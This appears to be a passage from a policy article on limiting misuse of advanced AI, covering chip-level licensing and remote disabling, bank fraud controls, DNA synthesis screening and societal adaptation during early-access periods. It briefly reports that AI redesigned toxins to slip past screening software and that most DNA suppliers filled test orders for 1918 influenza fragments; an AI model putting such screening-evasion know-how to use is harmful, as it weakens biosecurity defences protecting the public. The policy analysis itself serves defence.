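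### When restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes warns that restrictions can push people towards unmonitored models. He cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows how many offenders move to private models when a government restricts others, and office workers who break a company rule are poor evidence of how criminals behave. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities or specific threats.

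One proposal would build more of the controls into the chips. A sealed component would check how the owner used a chip and prove to an inspector that the owner had followed certain rules, without revealing the model or its data. Chips would record large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority, and a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its functions. The most capable models would run only on registered machines, to prevent secret copying.

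Existing chips would keep working for years without such a component. Gomes compares this to the gradual removal of leaded petrol. Computers kept off the internet would need licences renewed in person. Much of today's secure technology works on ordinary processors, which were about 12 times slower than graphics processors in tests with DeepSeek models. Chip makers would also have to agree to the scheme or be required to adopt it by law.

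Gomes's proposal would be hard to apply to people who run open models at home. Its rules would take effect only above set amounts of training, so they might not cover someone who runs or slightly alters a small model. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy would also make it hard to tie that model to registered machines.

A government able to disable chips remotely could use that power against a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that competed with businesses it favored. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve such an order, as with some nuclear weapons. He also wants independent audits, records that nobody can secretly alter, and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Other countries might still refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could help switch off.

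### Payments and physical materials

Banks' checks on payments work regardless of which AI model an offender used. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank transfer fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank that lets fraudsters open accounts therefore loses money when those accounts are used for fraud.

Fraudsters get around these checks by using other people's accounts or asking for cryptocurrency. Even then, investigators can sometimes trace the money. In 2021 the US government recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that the company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers. Payment controls can do little about an attacker who doesn't want money.

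The state can still intervene in the supply of materials for biological weapons. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally need synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. An amateur with expert advice from a model at home would still have to pass these checks.

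Screening orders stops a buyer only if the supplier does it well, and much of it is voluntary. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers filled their test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A US framework from the same year required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Tse and colleagues name mandatory checks as one way to make a society more resilient to AI.

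Better AI can also weaken the checks. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. An update then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the checks would have to cover those machines too, much as some American states now want 3D printers to recognise gun parts. Checks are still better suited to DNA orders than to general-purpose printers, because far fewer customers order DNA and most of them work for an institution that a supplier can telephone.

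### Preparing during the lag

A state can also reduce the harm people do with a model once they have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation. The paper distinguishes this from attempts to change which abilities AI has or who can get them, just as building flood defences differs from cutting carbon emissions.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make the attempt more difficult by making its employees' contact details harder to find. Staff training, warnings about suspicious messages and tighter limits on who can open sensitive files make the attempt less likely to succeed. If the criminal still gets in, false documents among the real ones can make the stolen files less useful.

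Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring whether it works. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known, and AI may leave much less time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the best closed models for defence while they are ahead, for example to find and fix software flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

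Commey's model gives a rough estimate of the chance that a defender with early access to an AI model puts protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. If protection takes about five months on average, as Commey assumes, the chance is about 42 per cent with three months of early access and 63 per cent with seven. For a defender who needs two years on average, the figures are only 10 and 20 per cent.

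Three to seven months is long enough to fix some software flaws, even though organisations install patches slowly. The defenders who received Mythos Preview early had about four months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 was released. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks reports of flaws found with AI and sends the urgent ones to organisations that can act on them. The announcement did not include the number of flaws repaired.

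Other measures, such as stockpiling vaccines, cleaning indoor air and passing new laws, can take years. Governments would have to start them before a dangerous model appeared, based on forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do. Some of those forecasts would be wrong, so it makes sense to begin with measures that are useful anyway, such as offline backups and better ventilation.

Early access also has to reach the right people, including volunteers who maintain widely used free software. Commey recommends tying its length to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a fixed number of months. A developer could then delay publication until the most exposed organisations were ready, unless a rival published a similar model first.
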